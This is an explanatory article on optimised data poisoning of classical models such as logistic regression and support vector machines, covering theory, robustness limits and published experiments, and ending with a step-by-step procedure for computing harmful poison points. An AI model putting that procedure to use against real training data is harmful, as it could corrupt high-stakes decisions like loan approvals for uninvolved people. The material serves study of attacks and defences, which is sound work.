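# Optimised data poisoning: how small changes to training data can badly damage high-stakes models

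## What is optimised data poisoning?

Data poisoning means deliberately altering a machine-learning model's training data to make the trained model fail. It is part of adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on such models and ways of resisting them. In optimised data poisoning, the attacker chooses a quantity to increase, usually the trained model's error, and computes the altered examples that would increase it most. A few such examples can do much more damage than the same number of random mistakes.

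Poisoning doesn't always require mathematics. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers, lists Microsoft's chatbot Tay as a real case. Microsoft built Tay to pick up language from its users, and it picked up offensive statements. Researchers study optimised poisoning mainly to learn how much damage a small amount of bad data can do, which they test by searching for the most harmful data.

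### Training, loss and gradients

Suppose a lender wants to use records of past borrowers to predict which applicants will repay a loan. Each record has features, such as income, existing debt and years in the current job, and a label, which is 1 if the borrower repaid and 0 if not. The lender rescales every feature to run from 0 to 1.

A model is a formula with adjustable numbers in it, its parameters. Logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no predictions, has one parameter per feature, plus a constant. It multiplies each feature by its parameter, adds up the results and squeezes the sum into a probability of repayment:

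$$m_\theta(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\theta^\top x}}$$

Here $x$ is the applicant's list of features, $\theta$ the list of parameters, and $\theta^\top x$ the weighted sum.

The lender trains the model by choosing $\theta$ to minimise the loss, a score of how wrong the model is. In logistic regression, the loss on one record is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what happened. If a borrower repaid and the model had put the chance of repayment at 0.9, the loss is about 0.1; if it had put the chance at 0.1, the loss is about 2.3. Confident mistakes therefore have the highest loss. The lender picks the parameters with the smallest total loss over all its records, usually after adding a penalty on large parameters (regularisation) that keeps the model from fitting quirks of the data.

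For most models no formula gives the best parameters directly, so the computer finds them in steps. The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one per parameter, each giving how fast the loss rises when that parameter increases slightly. A small step in the opposite direction lowers the loss. Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, write the usual update as

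$$\theta^{(t)} = \theta^{(t-1)} - \frac{\alpha}{|B|} \sum_{i \in B} \nabla_\theta\, \ell\big(\theta^{(t-1)}; x_i, y_i\big)$$

where $B$ is the batch of records in use at step $t$, $\ell$ the loss on one record, $\nabla_\theta$ the gradient and $\alpha$ the step size. Every record in the batch adds its own term to the sum. Whoever controls a record controls a share of each step in which it appears.

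### What the attacker may change

The learner is the person or system that trains the model, here the lender, and does not know that anything is wrong with the data. A poison point is a training example that the attacker has added or altered. The budget is the limit on the attacker, and the feasible set is the range of values a poison point may take. For example, every feature in the lender's rescaled data must lie between 0 and 1, and every pixel in an image must have a valid brightness. Without such limits, the problem would often have no sensible answer, because an attacker could put one point arbitrarily far from all the others.

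When the attacker adds points, the budget is usually a poisoning rate, $p/(n+p)$, where $n$ is the number of genuine points and $p$ the number of poison points. Adding 50 poison records to 950 genuine ones therefore gives a rate of 5%. Some papers use $p/n$ instead, which gives 5.3% for the same attack. In *Manipulating Machine Learning*, Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018) attacked models that predict numbers from health, loan and housing data. They note that researchers seldom consider rates above 20%. An attacker who contributes to a crowdsourced dataset can reasonably control only a small fraction of it, and at higher rates it may be impossible to learn an accurate model.

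Altering existing records requires a different budget, and Sosnin and colleagues distinguish two versions. In the first, the attacker may alter up to a set number of records, changing each feature by at most $\epsilon$ and each label by at most $\nu$. If $\epsilon = 0$, the attacker can change only the labels, which researchers call label flipping. If $\nu = 0$, the attacker can change only the features, and the attack is clean-label if the changes are small enough that the labels still look correct to a person. In the second version, the attacker may replace up to a set number of records with anything from the feasible set.

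The best way to poison a dataset depends on how the attacker measures the size of the changes. *Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners* (Mei and Zhu, 2015) shows this with a hypothetical attack on a climate record. The data gave the number of frozen days per year on Lake Mendota in Wisconsin from 1900 to 2000, and a straight line fitted to them slopes downward, indicating a warming trend. The attacker wants to flatten the line while changing the recorded numbers as little as possible. If the attacker minimises the sum of the squared changes, the best attack makes small changes to nearly all the years. If the attacker minimises the sum of their absolute sizes, the best attack alters only one of the 101 years, which a check for unusual records would detect much more easily.

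### What the attacker wants

An indiscriminate attack raises the model's error on ordinary inputs. The lender's model would start to misjudge applicants of all kinds, refusing some who would repay and accepting some who would not. A targeted attack changes the predictions only for chosen inputs or a chosen group, such as the self-employed. A backdoor attack makes the model give the answer the attacker wants whenever an application contains a trigger, which is a signal the attacker has chosen, such as an unusual but permitted combination of entries. The model behaves normally on all other applications.

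These attacks differ in what the attacker must control and in how visible the damage is. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) note that backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both the training data and the inputs at the time of use, because someone has to plant the trigger and later present it. A successful indiscriminate attack lowers the model's measured accuracy, whereas targeted and backdoor attacks are designed to leave it largely intact. Vassilev and colleagues class indiscriminate attacks under "availability", since they make the model useless to everybody, and the other two under "integrity".

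All three differ from the better-known adversarial example, which is an input, such as an image or a loan application, altered so that an already trained model gets it wrong. That attack leaves the model unchanged and affects only the altered input. Poisoning changes what the model learns, and as Sosnin and colleagues point out, it can influence every parameter and every later prediction, including those for people who have no connection with the attacker. A backdoor is the most similar to an adversarial example because it also needs a special input, but its trigger doesn't work on a model trained on clean data. The European Commission's *Article 15* page, which carries the cybersecurity rules of the EU's AI Act, also lists data poisoning and inputs designed to cause mistakes as separate threats that high-risk systems must address where appropriate.

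### What the attacker knows

At one extreme, the attacker knows the lender's records, its list of features, the type of model and the training settings. Researchers call this the white-box case. Real attackers rarely know this much, but researchers study the case because it is the worst one, which also makes it the right test for a defence.

At the other extreme, which Vassilev and colleagues call black-box, the attacker knows little or nothing about the system and can at most send it inputs and read the answers. Many levels of partial knowledge fall between these extremes. For instance, the attacker may know the kind of model but not the data, or may have similar data but not the lender's own. Attackers commonly make up for what they don't know by using a surrogate, which is a stand-in dataset or model. They compute the poison points against the surrogate and rely on them to work against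 the real model too, a property called transfer. Cinà and colleagues found that most poisoning attacks without full knowledge work this way.

Different papers use these labels differently. The "black-box" attacker of Jagielski and colleagues lacks the training data, but has a substitute dataset and knows both the features and the learning algorithm. Vassilev and colleagues would call that grey-box. So an attacker described as "black-box" may still know a good deal.

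### The problem in symbols and in words

With goal, knowledge and budget settled, the attack becomes an optimisation problem that has another one inside it, a bilevel problem. Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt (2026), in *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression*, state it for the very type of model that the lender uses. With the notation slightly generalised, it reads

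$$\max_{D_p \in \Phi} \; L\big(D_{\text{eval}}, \hat\theta\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat\theta \in \arg\min_{\theta} \Big\{ L\big(D_{\text{tr}} \cup D_p, \theta\big) + \lambda \lVert \theta \rVert^2 \Big\}$$

$D_{\text{tr}}$ is the lender's genuine data, $D_p$ is the set of poison points, and $\Phi$ is the feasible set, which includes the budget limit. $L$ is the total loss, $\lambda \lVert \theta \rVert^2$ is the penalty on large parameters, and $\hat\theta$ is the parameters the lender ends up with. $D_{\text{eval}}$ is clean data on which the attacker measures success.

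The attacker chooses the poison records so that, after the lender has trained the model as well as it can on genuine and poison records together, the model does as badly as possible on clean records. In the version of Costa and colleagues, the attacker fixes the number of added records and their labels in advance, for example twenty borrowers labelled "repaid", and computes only their features. The lender's half of the problem is ordinary training. The penalty appears only in that half because it is part of the lender's training procedure and doesn't affect how the attacker's success is measured.

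This is hard because the poison points affect the attacker's objective only through the trained parameters $\hat\theta$. To find out what a slightly different poison record would do, the attacker has to work out how the lender's whole model would change in response.

The same formulation covers the other goals with a change to the objective. The attack is indiscriminate if $D_{\text{eval}}$ represents applicants in general and targeted if it contains only a chosen subset, as *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) explains. Cinà and colleagues give a fuller version for targeted attacks, in which the attacker seeks the wrong answer on the chosen inputs while keeping the error on all others low. For a backdoor, the chosen inputs contain the trigger.

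This formulation assumes that the lender trains on all the data it receives and that training reaches the true minimum of the loss. The second assumption holds for logistic regression but not for a neural network, where the result of training depends on the random starting values and the order of the data. Sosnin and colleagues therefore replace the inner minimum with the actual sequence of training steps, keeping the starting values and data order fixed.

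An optimised attack may not be the strongest possible. Mei and Zhu note that bilevel problems are NP-hard in general, so no known method solves all of them efficiently. Most researchers settle for a good solution found by following gradients. Costa and colleagues tried to find provably optimal attacks on eight datasets, but found it difficult to certify that no more damaging attack was possible. The damage measured in an experiment is therefore a minimum, and an attacker with a better method might do more.

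### High-stakes uses

How much data poisoning matters depends on what the model is used for. A use is high-stakes when a wrong prediction seriously harms someone, when it is hard to undo, or when the errors fall on rare cases. Drug dosing and mortgage approval are high-stakes by this definition, but film recommendation is not.

Lawmakers use similar tests. Under Article 7 of the AI Act, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, one criterion for adding a use to the high-risk list is whether its outcome is "easily corrigible or reversible". Harm to health, safety or fundamental rights never counts as easily corrigible or reversible. The rules for listed uses apply from 2 December 2027, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 7*. In the United States, the test in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, a memo from the government's personnel office (OPM),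 is whether a system's output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on, for example, someone's access to a job.

Rarity also matters because errors about a small group barely change a model's overall accuracy, which is only one way to measure damage. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 applicants belong to such a group. A model that is wrong about all 20 and right about everyone else is still 98% accurate.

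### The 2012 attack on support vector machines

Data poisoning predates optimised data poisoning. Vassilev and colleagues trace the first known attack to 2006, against software that generated signatures for detecting computer worms. An attack on spam filters followed in 2008. It relied on an insight specific to those filters, which was that emails stuffed with words common in legitimate mail could make a filter start blocking good messages.

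In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) used calculation instead of insight to design the poisoned data. Cinà and colleagues call this the pioneering work on bilevel poisoning. A support vector machine separates two classes with the boundary that leaves the widest margin between them. Biggio and colleagues worked out how that boundary shifts when one training point moves a little. This let them take an ordinary example with a flipped label and move it, step by step, in whichever direction raised the model's error on a separate set of clean data.

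They tested this on images of handwritten digits, in pairs such as 7 against 1, with 100 training images. Adding one image, a poisoning rate of about 1%, raised the classification error from 2–5% to 15–20% in the runs they displayed. The search began with a mislabelled digit, so the error at its starting point shows the effect of a single random label flip. The computed image did far more damage. The search changed the image in a way a person can follow, straightening the lower part of a 7 labelled "1" until it looked more like a 1.

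The attacker in this experiment had several advantages. Biggio and colleagues assumed the attacker knew all the training data, which they called generally unrealistic, and suggested that a surrogate dataset could be used instead. The attacker also chose the label of the added point, which an outsider cannot do when trusted people assign the labels. The training set was also very small, at 100 images. When Biggio and colleagues repeated the experiment with more poison points and different random samples, the average error rose steadily with the poisoning rate, but the results varied widely between runs, which they attributed to the small samples.

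## Why can a few training points change a model so much?

Biggio and colleagues attacked a digit classifier with hundreds of inputs, but a model with a single parameter is enough to show why one computed training point did more damage than one random error.

### A line with one slope

Suppose a learner has 100 clean points. In each of them $x$ is either 0.2 or −0.2, and $y$ equals $x$. The learner fits the line $y = \theta x$ by least squares, which means choosing the slope with the smallest sum of squared errors. For this model there is a formula for the best slope:

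$$\hat\theta = \frac{\sum xy}{\sum x^2}$$

Every clean point adds 0.04 to both the top and the bottom. Both sums are 4, so the slope is 1 and the line fits perfectly.

An attacker now adds one point at (1, −1). The numerator falls to 3 and the denominator rises to 5, so the slope drops to 3/5. A poisoning rate of just under 1% has cut the slope by 40%. Four such points, a rate of 3.8%, bring the numerator and therefore the slope to 0, so the model predicts 0 for every input.

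An ordinary label error, such as a point at (0.2, −0.2), also has a $y$ with the wrong sign, but adding it only lowers the slope to 0.98. It would take 100 of these points to bring the slope to 0.

Each poison point pulls on the line much harder than a clean point does. Least squares picks the slope at which the pulls balance, and a point's pull is $x(y - \theta x)$, its position times its residual (the gap between its actual $y$ and the line). When the slope is 0, each clean point pulls it upwards with a strength of 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so all hundred together pull with a strength of 4. Each poison point pulls it downwards with a strength of 1, so four of them balance the hundred clean points.

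Statisticians call the part of a point's influence that depends on its position its leverage. In the one-slope model, a point's leverage is $x^2/\sum x^2$, where the sum includes the point itself, so the leverages of all the points add up to 1. After the attacker adds one point at $x = 1$, that point has a leverage of 0.2 and each clean point has 0.008. To do harm, a point also needs a large residual. A point at (1, 1) has the same leverage but a residual of zero, so it leaves the slope at exactly 1. Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, derived the same rule for regressions in economics, where the most influential observations combine an unusual position with a large residual.

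### The influence formula

Most models have many parameters and no formula for the best ones, but a classic result from statistics gives the approximate effect of any one point. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought it into modern machine learning. Suppose the learner minimises the average loss over $n$ points, and someone gives a point $z$ a small extra weight $\varepsilon$. The best parameters then change at the rate

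$$\frac{d\hat\theta}{d\varepsilon}\Big|_{\varepsilon=0} = -H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta\, \ell(z;\hat\theta)$$

The gradient on the right is the point's push on the parameters. $H$ is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that measures how steeply the average loss rises as the parameters move away from their best values. Multiplying by its inverse in effect divides the push by that steepness. Adding one whole point corresponds to $\varepsilon = 1/n$.

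In the one-slope example, with half the squared error as the loss, the point at (1, −1) has a gradient of 2, and $H$ is 4/100 = 0.04. The formula gives −2/0.04 = −50, and multiplying by 1/100 predicts a change of −0.5. The true change was −0.4, and the prediction is too large because the formula leaves out the steepness that the new point adds. For the ordinary label error, the formula predicts −0.02, which is almost exactly right.

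Koh and Liang checked the formula on a logistic regression that recognises handwritten digits. They took the 500 training images with the largest predicted effect on one test image and retrained the model without each one in turn. The predicted changes closely matched the actual ones. The formula is less accurate for groups of points. For four points at (1, −1), it predicts a change of −2, twice the true change. In *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, Basu, You and Feizi (2019) found that a second-order correction made predictions for groups more accurate in linear models.

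The Hessian also explains why some parameters are much easier to move than others. Suppose 20 of the lender's 1,000 borrowers are self-employed, and the model has a parameter for self-employment. Changing that parameter alters the predictions for only those 20 people, so the average loss hardly rises. The Hessian in that direction is therefore small, and dividing by it gives a large effect. A few false records of self-employed borrowers who defaulted will move the parameter a long way. The same number of false records would barely move the parameter for income, because nearly all 1,000 records help determine it.

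A training point can do harm even if its label is correct. Koh and Liang trained a model to tell 1s from 7s, then calculated how each training image affected its recognition of a particular 7. Many of the training 7s made the model less sure that the test image was a 7. When they left the Hessian out of the calculation, every training 7 appeared to help.

How hard a point can push also depends on the type of loss. In least squares, a point's push grows without limit as its $y$ moves away from the line. In logistic regression, the push is the point's list of features multiplied by the probability that the model gave to the wrong label. That probability cannot exceed 1, so the size of the point's features limits its push. Points that the model gets badly wrong still push hardest, so, as Koh and Liang note, outliers can dominate the parameters.

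### Why coordinated points do more

Added points that pull a model in opposite directions can cancel each other out. Suppose the attacker in the one-slope example adds two points at (1, −1) and two at (1, 3). All four are equally far from the line, but the slope stays at exactly 1, whereas four points at (1, −1) reduced it to 0.

Random errors often behave like the mixed set, with some above the line and some below. If their directions are random, the combined pull of $k$ errors typically grows only with the square root of $k$, whereas the pull of $k$ coordinated points grows in proportion to $k$. A hundred random errors then have about the same effect as ten coordinated points of equal strength.

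A fully coordinated attack can consist of a single point repeated. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) point out in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* that, for a fixed model, the set of poison points with the highest total loss consists of copies of the one point in the feasible set with the highest loss. The model changes as poison is added, so real attacks usually need a few different points.

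The number of points an attacker needs depends on how badly the attacker's target model fits the clean data. In *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence*, Suya, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2020) studied attackers who choose a target model in advance and add points one at a time to steer the learner towards it. They proved a limit on how far the learner's model can still be from the target after a given number of points. The limit shrinks as the attacker adds points and is larger for targets that fit the clean data badly.

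### What limits the effect

Regularisation, the penalty on large parameters, adds steepness in every direction. In the one-slope example, a penalty of $\theta^2$ adds 1 to the bottom of the formula. The clean slope is then 4/5, and one poison point lowers it to 3/6, a fall of 0.3 instead of 0.4. The protection is greatest for parameters that few records constrain, because there the penalty makes up most of the steepness. But the penalty also makes the clean model less accurate, since the slope is 0.8 even without an attacker, when the right answer is 1. And four poison points still bring the top of the fraction, and therefore the slope, to zero, whatever the size of the penalty.

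The size of the feasible set often matters more. If poison points must have $x$ between −0.5 and 0.5, and $y$ no larger in magnitude than $x$, the attacker needs 16 points to bring the slope to 0. If $x$ must stay between −0.2 and 0.2, where the clean data are, the attacker needs 100. With no limit on $y$, a single point at (1, −4) does the same, and a point at (1, −1000) gives a slope of about −199. Steinhardt and colleagues conclude that a learner that trains on everything it receives has no real protection, because even one point can sometimes change the model arbitrarily.

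A fixed range can be a loose limit. If one very rich applicant sets the top of the lender's income scale, nearly all the genuine records lie near the bottom, and the attacker can place poisoned records in the empty space above them.

### A limit that applies to every learner

So far the learner has minimised an ordinary loss. A more careful learner could do better, but there is a limit to how much better. The usual starting point is the contamination model that the statistician Peter Huber introduced in 1964. The learner wants to know about a clean distribution $P$, but its data come from the mixture

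$$(1-\eta)\,P + \eta\,Q$$

where $\eta$ is the contaminated fraction, equivalent to the poisoning rate, and $Q$ can be anything at all. The learner sees only the mixture. If two different clean distributions could have produced the same mixture, no method can tell which of them is the true one.

Suppose the lender has 950 genuine records, 50 of them from self-employed borrowers, all of whom repaid. The attacker adds 50 records of self-employed borrowers who defaulted, for a poisoning rate of 5%. The lender would have the same data if the 50 genuine self-employed borrowers had defaulted and the attacker had added 50 who repaid. The lender can't tell which case it is in, so it has to guess. If it guesses wrong, it misjudges all self-employed applicants, who make up 50 in 950, or 5.3%, of all applicants.

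That figure is $\eta/(1-\eta)$, with $\eta$ at 5%. Kearns and Li proved the general result in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*. In their model, proposed by Leslie Valiant in 1985, each training example has a probability $\eta$ of being one that an adversary chooses freely. They showed that no learner can guarantee an error below $\varepsilon$ on every possible clean distribution unless $\eta$ is smaller than $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$, so an attacker with a fraction $\eta$ can force an error of about $\eta/(1-\eta)$. Like the lender example, the proof uses two possible truths and an adversary who makes them look identical. It covers all learners, including those with unlimited computing power.

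More data doesn't remove the limit, because the number of poisoned examples grows with the dataset. Learning also takes many more examples when the poisoning rate is just below the limit. According to *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound*, the number needed grows at least in proportion to $\varepsilon/\Delta^2$, where $\Delta$ is the distance between the actual rate and the limit. Halving $\Delta$ therefore requires about four times as many examples.

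Random label errors do far less damage. If someone flips 20% of the lender's labels at random, about 40 of the 50 self-employed borrowers still appear as having repaid, so the majority label is correct. Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* that, in theory, many efficient learning methods can be adapted to reach any desired accuracy as long as fewer than half the labels are flipped at random.

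The Kearns–Li result is a worst case over clean distributions. Some datasets allow this much damage, but one with no suitable group of borrowers may allow less. A learner with outside knowledge, such as a trusted sample of self-employed borrowers, could also avoid having to guess.

### Why ordinary training can do much worse

In principle, a learner can get fairly close to the limit. Kearns and Li showed that a learner can keep its error to a little over $4\eta$ by picking the rule with the fewest mistakes on a large enough sample. This works without identifying the poisoned points.

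Ordinary training has no such guarantee. Suppose the learner in the one-slope example only wants to predict whether $y$ is positive or negative, and the attacker adds a fifth point at (1, −1). The slope becomes −1/9, and the model gets the sign wrong on every clean point, even though only 4.8% of the training data is poisoned. A learner that minimised the number of mistakes would have made no errors on clean data. It would have chosen a positive slope, which gets 5 of the 105 training points wrong, over a negative slope, which gets 100 wrong.

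Least squares fails here because its loss grows with the size of each error, and the errors on the five distant points can be very large. People still use losses of this kind because they are easy to minimise. The number of mistakes is much harder to minimise. A small change in the parameters usually leaves it the same, so there is no gradient to follow, and searching through all possible rules generally takes far too long. Robust training methods are designed to get closer to the limit with a reasonable amount of computation.

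It can also matter whether the attacker chooses which records to corrupt. In Kearns and Li's malicious noise model, chance decides which examples the adversary controls. In the nasty noise model, the adversary sees the whole dataset and then picks which records to replace. Blanc and colleagues proved that this extra power makes essentially no difference to efficient methods that must work on any clean distribution, but can make an arbitrarily large difference if the distribution is fixed in advance. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, they built learning tasks where an efficient method can tolerate a certain rate of malicious noise, but no efficient method can tolerate even a small fraction of that rate of nasty noise. These tasks are artificial, so real datasets may not have such a gap.

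### Which datasets are easy to poison

Some datasets hardly suffer from the best known attacks, even when the learner has no defence, which is surprising given how bad the worst case is. Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tried to explain why in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* They ran four leading attacks on linear models, which separate two classes with a straight boundary. Each attack could add poisoned points equal to 3% of the clean data, which made up 2.9% of the combined training set. The four attacks mostly did about equally well on any given dataset, but the results varied enormously between datasets.

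Suya and colleagues first worked out the best possible attack in a simple case. The data has one feature, which follows a bell curve with the same spread in each class, and poison points must lie between $-u$ and $u$. The attacker needs only two kinds of point, far-left points labelled as the right-hand class and far-right points labelled as the left-hand class. With enough poison points and a wide enough range, the attack reverses the direction of the classifier. If the centres of the classes are four standard deviations apart, the error then rises from 2.3% to 97.7%. With fewer poison points or a narrower range, the attacker can only shift the boundary, which does less harm when few clean points lie near it.

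Three properties therefore matter: how far apart the classes are, how spread out each class is, and how much room the feasible set gives the attacker. For linear models in general, Suya and colleagues proved an upper limit on the damage:

$$\text{error after poisoning} \;\le\; L_{\text{clean}} + \frac{p}{n}\,\ell(\text{width})$$

$L_{\text{clean}}$ is the average loss of the clean model on clean data, $p/n$ is the number of poison points per clean point, and $\ell(\text{width})$ is the loss on a point that is wrong by the full width of the feasible set, measured across the boundary. Well-separated classes make $L_{\text{clean}}$ small, and a narrow feasible set makes $\ell(\text{width})$ small. The limit can be loose, so a high value doesn't prove that a dataset is vulnerable.

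They then measured these properties on real data. The table gives their results for support vector machines. Separation is measured across the clean model's boundary.

| Task | Error before poisoning (%) | Error added by the best attack (points) | Separation ÷ spread | Separation ÷ feasible width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten 1 or 7 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 6.25 | 0.23 |
| Handwritten 6 or 9 | 0.3 | 2.7 | 6.92 | 0.24 |
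| High or low income (Adult) | 21.5 | 3.2 | 9.65 | 0.33 |
| Handwritten 4 or 9 | 4.3 | 6.6 | 4.44 | 0.14 |
| Dog or fish photos | 0.8 | 7.9 | 5.14 | 0.05 |
| Spam or genuine email (Enron) | 2.9 | 31.9 | 1.18 | 0.01 |
| Enron without borderline emails | 0.2 | 33.1 | 1.18 | 0.01 |

The most robust tasks lost about one percentage point of accuracy for each percentage point of poisoned training data, while the spam filter lost more than ten times as much. Accuracy before the attack was a poor predictor of this loss. The spam filter without borderline emails was almost perfect before the attack, but its accuracy then collapsed. The income model was already wrong about a fifth of the time and hardly got worse.

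These results are correlations across seven tasks, two of which use versions of the same dataset. The income figures also depend on which test points are used. Suya and colleagues computed the two ratios only on test points that the clean model got right. When they used all the test points, the ratios for the income data matched its final error but not the increase in error. They also tested the role of the feasible set directly by narrowing it with a filter that removed unusual emails from the Enron data. The ratio of separation to feasible width rose from 0.01 to 0.11, but spam and genuine email were still poorly separated, and the added error fell only from 31.9 points to 25.6.

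Steinhardt and colleagues found a similar contrast with a stronger filter, which removed points too far from the true centre of each class. No real learner knows those true centres. With this filter, none of their attacks raised the error above 4% on the 1-or-7 digits or the dog and fish photos, even at a poisoning rate of 23%. On IMDB film reviews, a rate of 2.9% raised the error from 12% to 23%. They attribute this to the very large number of features in the review data, many of them irrelevant, which let an attacker do harm with points that don't look unusual.

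### How much poison one prediction withstands

These figures are averages over many inputs, and some inputs are easier to attack than others. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) proposes a rule for a single input. Suppose the most data-efficient learner needs $n$ clean examples to get that input right. Under the conjecture, no defence can withstand more than about $N/n$ poisoned examples in a training set of $N$, and an attacker who poisons that many can reduce any learner to guessing on that input.

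The reasoning is that if a learner needs $n$ examples to understand a task, and one example in $n$ is poisoned, a typical batch of $n$ examples contains poison. If a prediction takes 500 clean examples to learn, it could withstand on the order of 100 poisoned examples in a dataset of 50,000, or one in every 500. This estimate leaves out a constant factor, so the true number could be several times higher or lower.

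The lender example fits this pattern. One genuine borrower in 19 is self-employed, so the lender needs about 19 records to learn anything about the group. Dividing 950 by 19 gives 50, the number of records the attacker used. By this rule, an attacker needs fewer poisoned records to spoil predictions about rare cases, because those predictions take more data to learn.

Wang and colleagues proved the conjecture for three kinds of task. In one, each class corresponds to one recognisable type of input, and the learner only has to match types to labels. In another, the inputs have nothing in common, so the learner has to memorise each answer. In the third, each class follows a bell curve in many dimensions. Real datasets lie between these cases. The attacker in the conjecture also knows the clean distribution and can remove records as well as add them. Suya and colleagues argue that the rule can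 therefore overstate the threat from attackers who can only add points and want to raise the overall error. They also note that $n$ is usually unknown.

### Published findings that depend on a few records

Small groups of points can also decide a result when nobody has attacked the data. Broderick and colleagues looked for the smallest share of a study's data whose removal would overturn its conclusion. Testing every possible set is impractical, because even removing each set of 4 points from 400 would take more than a billion analyses. Instead, they used the influence formula to score each observation, removed those that most supported the conclusion and reran the analysis to check that the conclusion changed.

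One of the studies that Broderick and colleagues re-examined was about Medicaid, the US public health insurance for people on low incomes. In 2008 Oregon used a lottery to decide who could join, which created a natural experiment. The study found that coverage improved all seven of the health measures they re-examined. On one measure, people with coverage had 1.3 more days a month when poor health did not interfere with their usual activities. Removing 10 of about 22,000 responses made that result statistically insignificant, and removing 73 reversed its sign. Removing 275 responses, or 1.2%, reversed the sign of even the most robust of the seven results.

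In a study of about 16,500 households in Mexico, removing one household from the data changed whether small loans appeared to lower or raise business profits. Neither estimate was statistically significant, so the change of sign means little. But removing 15 households, less than 0.1% of the sample, made the loans appear to raise profits by a statistically significant amount.

This sensitivity persists in larger samples. The usual margin of error shrinks as a study grows, but the effect of removing the most influential 1% of the data approaches a constant. Broderick and colleagues showed that whether the removal can reverse a finding depends on the finding's size relative to the noise in the data. If the influence scores follow a bell curve, removing 1% can reverse any finding smaller than about 0.027 times the noise. In a study of 22,000 people, a finding is statistically significant once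 it exceeds about 0.013 times the noise. Findings between those two values are therefore statistically significant, but removing 1% of the data can reverse them.

The comparison with poisoning has limits. Removing genuine records gives less power than inventing false ones, which makes the reversals more striking. But the sign of a small average effect is easier to change than the predictions of a model whose classes are far apart, and some of the findings that Broderick and colleagues examined survived the removal of 5% or even 10% of the data. Their method is also less reliable when it finds no small group of records that would reverse a result than when it finds one. Anyone can confirm a reversal by rerunning the analysis without those records, but *Approximations to worst-case data dropping* (2024) describes cases in which approximations of this kind miss such a group.

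## How are the most harmful points computed for simple models?

An attacker who adds records to a dataset has to invent them, whereas an analyst looking for the records that matter most to a result can score the ones already there. The attacker has far too many possibilities to try one by one. Twenty false loan applications with ten features each contain 200 numbers, so trying every combination of just ten values per number would mean retraining the lender's model $10^{200}$ times.

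For linear regression, logistic regression and support vector machines, the attacker can calculate effective poisoning points. With a penalty on large parameters, training these models has a single best solution, so the data determine the trained parameters. The attacker can adjust the points step by step in the direction that increases the damage fastest, choose a bad model and look for data that produces it, or try to solve for the most harmful points exactly. On some tasks, a rule of thumb does about as much damage without these calculations.

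### The hypergradient

The hypergradient is the rate at which the attacker's objective changes when a poison point changes, including the effect of retraining. Measuring it directly would take a separate retraining for every feature of every poison point, but a short derivation avoids this.

Let $x$ be the features of one poison point, and let $L$ be the learner's total training loss on genuine and poison data, with the penalty included. Training finds the parameters $\hat\theta$ where $L$ is lowest, so the gradient there is zero:

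$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta} = 0 \quad \text{at } \theta = \hat\theta$$

If the attacker moves the poison point slightly, the gradient at the old parameters is no longer zero. Retraining then shifts the parameters by just enough to bring it back to zero, so the two effects cancel:

$$\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial \theta^2}\,\frac{d\hat\theta}{dx} + \frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial \theta\,\partial x} = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \frac{d\hat\theta}{dx} = -\left(\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial \theta^2}\right)^{-1} \frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial \theta\,\partial x}$$

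Multiplying this by the slope of the attacker's objective $A$ with respect to the parameters gives the hypergradient:

$$\frac{dA}{dx} = \frac{\partial A}{\partial \theta}\,\frac{d\hat\theta}{dx}$$

The matrix in brackets is the Hessian, which also appears in the influence formula. This formula gives the effect of moving a point rather than adding weight to it. Mei and Zhu derived a more general version that also covers learners with constrained parameters. The derivation only works if the Hessian has an inverse. Costa and colleagues show that the penalty guarantees this in logistic regression.

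The one-slope model makes it easy to check the formula. Take the same 100 clean points and put one poison point at (1, 0). The slope is then 4/5, or 0.8. With half the squared error as the loss, the poison point contributes $\theta x^2 - xy$ to the gradient. This contribution changes at a rate of $2\theta x - y = 1.6$ as $x$ increases and $-x = -1$ as $y$ increases. The Hessian is the sum of all the $x^2$, which is 5. The formula therefore gives

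$$\frac{d\hat\theta}{dx} = -\frac{1.6}{5} = -0.32, \qquad \frac{d\hat\theta}{dy} = \frac{1}{5} = 0.2$$

Differentiating the exact slope, $(4 + xy)/(4 + x^2)$, gives the same two numbers.

The attacker wants large errors on the clean points, where the average squared error is $0.04(1-\hat\theta)^2$. The slope $\hat\theta$ is already below 1, so lowering it further raises the error. The attacker should therefore increase $x$ and reduce $y$. If both must lie between −1 and 1, $x$ is already at its limit, so the attacker can only lower $y$, until the point reaches the corner (1, −1). The slope is then 0.6, and the error on the clean points is four times the error at (1, 0).

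### Refit, differentiate, step, project

An attack on a real model repeats this calculation many times:

1. Choose starting positions for the poison points, often genuine records with the wrong label.
2. Refit the model on the genuine and poison data together.
3. Calculate the hypergradient for each poison point.
4. Move each point a small step in the direction that increases the attacker's objective.
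5. Project the points, which means replacing any value outside the feasible set with the nearest allowed one.
6. Return to the second step, and stop when the objective no longer rises.

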